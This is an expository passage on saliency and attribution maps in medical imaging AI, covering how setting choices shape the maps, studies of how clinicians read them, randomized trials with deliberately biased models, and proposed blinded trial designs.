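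Published averages can hide how much the map for a single image depends on the chosen settings. When Bansal and colleagues varied the settings for ordinary networks, the localization score of a single image had a standard deviation of about half its mean, although the dataset average was much more stable. A researcher comparing methods on thousands of images may therefore see little effect, while a doctor looking at one patient's scan may see a different explanation after a small change of settings.

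Settings that make a map cleaner can also hide differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues compared maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with the plain gradient map of the resistant version, a different network with much lower accuracy. The average SSIM was 0.239 when both maps were plain gradients, but 0.377 when the ordinary network's map came from guided backpropagation. Adding more noisy copies in SmoothGrad also increased similarity by a factor of up to 1.4. Part of this increase may come from SSIM's low scores for noisy maps. But a user who saw only the cleaned-up maps would be less likely to notice that the networks behave differently.

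The study did not include Grad-CAM. According to Bansal and colleagues, methods that enlarge a feature map have no settings in principle, but Grad-CAM users still choose the layer, whether to differentiate the logit or the probability, whether to keep negative scores, and where to set the threshold. Appearance also influenced the standard formula, since Selvaraju and colleagues rejected absolute gradients partly because the maps looked worse.

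Benchmarks involve similar choices. Saporta's team smoothed the Integrated Gradients maps before computing IoU, with a filter 100 pixels wide for DenseNet-121 and 50 pixels wide for the other two networks. They chose these widths on separate validation images, so the tuning did not inflate the test scores. But it still favored maps that resembled the radiologists' outlines, whether or not those maps described the network better.

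Many applied studies have no outlines to tune against. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024), about tuberculosis screening of immigrants and refugees bound for the United States, tried Grad-CAM and XRAI and examined a small selection of the maps by eye. It accurately describes this step as mainly exploratory. The risk is greater when an analyst tries several methods and publishes maps from only the most convincing one.

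A simple calculation shows how quickly such a choice can produce a good-looking map. Suppose a map that has nothing to do with the network falls on the lesion 20% of the time. If an analyst tries eight such maps, and they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one falls on the lesion is

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$$

Real maps of the same image are related, so the true chance would usually be lower. It still rises with each additional method, layer or threshold. An analyst can avoid this by fixing these choices on one set of images and reporting the maps for another set, including the ones that look wrong.

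## How experts and other users read attribution maps

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not what the network responded to there. A bright patch over the lower left lung of an X-ray may cover a cloudy area that suggests pneumonia, part of the outline of the heart, and grain from the scanner. The network may have responded to any of these, and the map would look the same. The reader has to infer which one it was, and a doctor will probably think of the cloudy area first.

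In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticized the use of explanations such as heat maps in medicine, arguing that readers have to interpret the maps themselves and can come away with a false sense of understanding. According to a summary on MIT News, they accept that explanations can roughly describe how a system works in general, but consider them unreliable for individual decisions. Babic and colleagues made a similar argument and called the result "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. Only studies with people can test whether this false understanding changes their decisions.

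### How readers supply the reason

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared two groups who diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. One group saw only a network's prediction, and the other also saw explanations, including attribution maps. For one photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, the second group improved more and was more confident. A medical expert quoted in the paper thought the map had drawn attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome.

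That may well be how the map helped, but it isn't evidence that the network used the slant. The same region would have been bright if the network had responded to the distance between the eyes or to drooping eyelids. The researchers chose this photograph because the two groups differed so much on it, so it doesn't show how often maps help.

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* considered heat maps essential. One said the map boosted his confidence "because I can see what it saw". The map showed him where the network had found something, but he had to infer what it was. Another wanted the system to explain how it had reached its answer.

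A reader can also accept a wrong prediction because its map looks sensible. In *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians switched a heat map on and off over X-rays to see how consistently the tool picked out the features they thought important. A map that passes this check is weak evidence that the network is sound, because flawed networks often produce sensible maps too.

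Suppose that 80% of networks are sound, and that the attribution map highlights the expected region in 90% of images for a sound network and 60% for a flawed one. One map that highlights the expected region raises the probability that the network is sound from 80% to about 86%, while one that highlights a different region lowers it to 50%. With these invented numbers, an unexpected map is much more informative than an expected one, provided the reader takes it seriously.

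Readers may instead blame the map for a fault in the network. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, warns of an "illusion of interpretability" when maps match clinical intuition. But it also faults heat-map methods for highlighting surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artifacts, while noting that these features correlate with the labels in the training data. If a network has learned to rely on staples, a map that highlights them is correct, and a doctor who dismisses it as noise misses a warning about the network.

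### Studies with clinicians up to 2026

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies that tested explanations on a total of 861 clinicians. Most of the studies were small, with 33 having 10 participants or fewer, and only eight had a low risk of bias by the reviewers' criteria. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 studies. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

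| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Clinicians trust the system more | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnoses improve | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinicians are less likely to accept wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The third row looks more favourable to explanations than it should, because some of the studies compared AI with explanations to no AI at all. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans first unaided, then with a network's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The second increase was not statistically significant, so the prediction accounts for nearly all the gain. Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example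 of a positive effect.

Another study with a low risk of bias tested Grad-CAM in a working emergency department. The network was highly accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing its predictions and heat maps. Doctors therefore do not always over-rely on these tools, at least when they are treating real patients and have other information.

In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding detail to the explanations made the system harder to understand, left trust unchanged and lowered diagnostic accuracy. Another study tested how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output and found that they often understood less than they thought. This is a reason for caution about the first two rows of the table, which rely heavily on clinicians' own ratings.

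The last row matters most for over-reliance, but only six studies tested it directly. The two with positive results used explanations designed to make clinicians think twice. Ud Din and colleagues also report that clinicians in one of the negative studies followed 86% of deliberately wrong predictions, but that study used SHAP and a set of if-then rules. According to the review's list of methods, only two of the six studies used gradient-based maps. One was the breast cancer study, and the other, which used Grad-CAM, found no effect on safety.

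### Heat maps of deliberately biased models

A randomized trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, is the largest test of whether clinicians notice a network's flaw when a heat map reveals it. US regulators had called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent enough for clinicians to review.

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states. Each read nine online cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The first two cases were shown without AI to measure baseline accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants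 saw heat maps with the predictions, while 231 saw the predictions alone.

Some predictions came from ordinary diagnostic models and others from deliberately biased models. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Another linked excess weight to heart failure, and its maps highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

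Baseline accuracy was 73%. The table shows the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased predictions alone lowered participants' accuracy to 61.7%. With heat maps, accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher, but the difference was not significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease, which the researchers had intended as an obvious warning and expected participants to notice.

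Errors in the maps were probably not the cause. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that the researchers had trained the model in the bone example to predict age, then presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. Bones are a reasonable place to look for signs of age, so the map apparently showed correctly what the unsuitable model was using. The clinicians had the information they needed to notice the problem but did not use it.

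The trial doesn't show why. Some participants may not have looked at the map, some may have seen the bright bones without realizing what they implied, and others may have thought the map was faulty and trusted the prediction anyway. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's account that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". The participants were not specialists in reading X-rays, and radiologists might have done better. Each participant also saw only six AI cases, which gave them little chance to notice that the model kept diagnosing pneumonia in the very old. In a hospital, they might learn this over time.

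The trial does not support the stronger claim that heat maps make over-reliance worse. Biased predictions lowered accuracy, and showing maps did not prevent the drop, but accuracy with these predictions was slightly higher with maps than without them.

### Boxes drawn by radiologists

A randomized experiment in 2022 came closer to testing whether a plausible explanation increases reliance. The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician examined eight chest X-rays and then received advice that supposedly came from an AI tool, though radiologists had prepared all the advice and explanations. The advice was correct for six of the X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random for each physician.

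For one group, the explanation was a set of boxes around the important regions of the X-ray. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. The table shows how often physicians gave the right diagnosis:

| Advice | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes were clearly better when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, both groups did very badly, and the 2.5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a moderate harm, because it had only 429 diagnoses with wrong advice, compared with 1,306 with correct advice. Even if the 2.5-point difference is real, the boxes would lead to more correct diagnoses overall unless the advice was wrong more than three quarters of the time.

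The researchers also measured "simple trust", which is high when a physician agrees with the advice quickly. Boxes increased it for both correct and wrong advice, and the researchers warned that this could increase over-reliance. Part of the increase may reflect speed, because the measure divides agreement by time and physicians needed less time with the boxes. Suppose both groups accept 75% of the advice and reject 25%, but one takes 20 seconds and the other 24. Net agreement is 50 percentage points in both groups, but simple trust is 2.5 points per second in the first and 2.1 in the second.

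When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes only if the tool's stated confidence was low, while the other physicians did better with them only if it was high. Which of the two kinds of explanation physicians saw had no detectable effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt, so asking doctors whether an explanation influenced them is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions.

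No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation. Neat boxes drawn by radiologists are also easier to read than the blobs in a typical Grad-CAM map, which may miss the finding altogether.

### Wrong maps and misread maps

A map can lead to a bad decision because it is wrong or because the reader misunderstands or ignores a correct map. In Draelos and Carin's chest CT examples, a doctor who saw only the wrong Grad-CAM maps would have had good reason to distrust a network that was in fact using the lungs. The second problem apparently occurred with the age model. A better attribution method would help with the first problem but not the second, where readers need training, a different display or a warning in words.

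Most studies can't separate the effects of correct maps on users from those of false ones, because nobody knows whether the maps were correct. If clinicians accept a wrong prediction when the map highlights the lung, the network may have used the lung but misinterpreted it, or it may have used something else and the map may be false. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to control the map independently of the prediction.

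*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested how explanations affect doctors' decisions when they use a system that recommends insulin doses. Doctors chose a dose without AI, again after seeing the system's recommendation, and a third time after seeing an explanation. For 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation so that patient features appeared with the wrong contributions. Experts checked that no shuffled explanation was plausible by accident, and the researchers did not tell the doctors that anything was wrong. The recommended dose stayed the same, so a change between the second and third choices could have come from the false explanation or from having another chance to think.

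| Study | What the reader saw | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Biased age model | Wrong predictions with apparently correct maps | Failure to use a correct warning |
| Boxes drawn by radiologists | Correct or wrong advice with realistic boxes | Effect of the kind of explanation |
| Shuffled insulin explanations | Unchanged advice with false explanations | Harm from a wrong explanation |
| Neurosurgeons with SmoothGrad | A network's own predictions and maps | Benefit of adding a map, but not whether the map was correct |

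The insulin study used lists of patient data rather than images, and it included only 10 cases. But its design would be easy to adapt to attribution maps. Researchers could keep a network's prediction for an X-ray and replace the map with one for a different class or one from a network with random weights.

### Where maps help, and whether faithful ones help more

Maps have been more successful at simpler tasks. Colin, Fel and Cadene tested attribution methods with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios, because most measures for comparing such methods took little account of the people who would use them. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel concluded from tests with users that the maps were enough to identify biases in simple cases but ineffective in complex ones.

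One likely reason is that in simple cases the highlighted location is enough to explain the network's decision. If the maps for a wolf classifier keep highlighting the snow behind the wolves, a user doesn't need to know which property of the snow mattered. The network that distinguished doctors from nurses by faces and hairstyles was similar. But if two bird species differ only in their wing pattern, one would expect the map to highlight the wing for a good network and for many bad ones. The user would need to know whether the network responded to the wing's pattern, colour or outline.

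Fel gave two possible explanations for the failures. Networks may reason too differently from people, or the maps may contain too little information, since they show where a network found evidence but not what it found there. To address the second, he developed CRAFT, which extracts recurring visual concepts from a network to show what it found, and estimates how important each concept is. The accuracy of attribution still matters because, as Fel points out, the importance estimates implicitly use attribution methods.

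Another alternative is a counterfactual image, an altered version of the original that would change the network's answer. In a randomized study described in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 118 participants without specialist knowledge saw either counterfactual images or attribution maps from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though greater trust is an improvement only if the network is reliable. Their advantage is plausible because they show users what changed as well as where.

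Researchers often choose attribution methods by faithfulness scores, such as the area under a deletion curve, and hope that the most faithful maps will help people most. The two randomized trials give reason to doubt this. The age model's heat map was apparently faithful, but clinicians hardly benefited from it. The boxes on the chest X-rays came from radiologists, so they could not be faithful to any network, but physicians who saw them made better use of correct advice than those who saw a typical example.

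Faithfulness matters less to a doctor who only wants to locate a disease than to an engineer who wants to know whether a network relies on a hospital's mark in the image. Even with a faithful map, the engineer still has to recognize the mark, and deletion tests don't measure whether people can do this. Poolpol and colleagues still list the link between such tests and clinical usefulness as future research.

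### What experts can catch, and how to test it

The case for expert judgement is that an expert may notice a problem that the labels and outlines don't capture, while an automatic score measures only what its designers thought of. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave attribution maps the lowest average satisfaction score of the explanations they saw. One complained that the map focused on the most obvious boundaries and less on neighbouring areas, "which are the most dangerous from a surgical point of view". A deletion test could not have detected this problem, because it has no information about which mistakes would injure a patient.

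The surgeon's remark doesn't show whether the network neglected the dangerous areas or the map left them out. Researchers could test this by covering those areas in a set of images and measuring how much the output changes, or by counting the network's errors there. In the case of the doctors and nurses, the researchers went on to count the men and women in the training images, so their conclusion didn't rest on their reading of the maps. Relying on an expert's reading is riskier without a test of this kind, especially when the reading is used as evidence that a network is sound.

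Blinding would make such readings more trustworthy. *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* found that radiologists can overlook breast cancer in mammograms when they have earlier diagnostic information. According to the paper, this proves that the effect can occur, but it is likely to be weaker in most situations. Still, if earlier information can override what radiologists see in a scan, knowing the network's prediction could easily influence how they interpret a vague bright patch on a map. Experts who rate maps should therefore not know the network's prediction, whether it was correct, or which method produced the map.

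Some of the maps shown to experts should also be decoys, taken from a network with random weights or from another patient's scan. If experts find the decoys as convincing as the real maps, their approval is no evidence that the real maps are right. Even a clear preference for the real maps would show only that they contain some relevant information, not that they are accurate.

A further safeguard is to record the reader's opinion before showing the map, so that the map cannot influence it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* did this with diagnoses. Physicians saw 20 chest X-rays in random order and stated whether they thought air had leaked into the space around the lung. They then saw the AI system's annotation and decided whether to order a CT scan.

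Researchers could record the expected region in the same way, by asking readers to mark the area they would rely on themselves. Suppose a doctor expects evidence of infection in the lower left lung, but the map highlights an area near the collarbone. The doctor may then remember that tuberculosis often appears high in the lungs and decide that the map makes sense. If the doctor had already marked the lower left lung, researchers could see that the map was unexpected and needs an explanation. They can also count how often real maps match the marked areas and compare this with how often the decoys do.

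This would prevent readers from justifying whatever the map highlights after they see it, but a match would still measure plausibility, as overlap with any expert outline does. Asking for two answers also gives readers a second look at the image, which may itself improve their diagnosis. The neurosurgeons who read each scan three times also had this advantage. A control group that looks at the images again without AI would show how much of the improvement comes from the second look.

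A trial could combine these safeguards by using a network that researchers have confirmed relies on a planted feature, and showing doctors its correct and wrong predictions with both real and swapped maps. If doctors reject more correct predictions when the maps are swapped, the swapped maps are harming their judgment. If they accept wrong predictions equally often with either map, even when the real map highlights the planted feature, they are not using the correct warning it provides.
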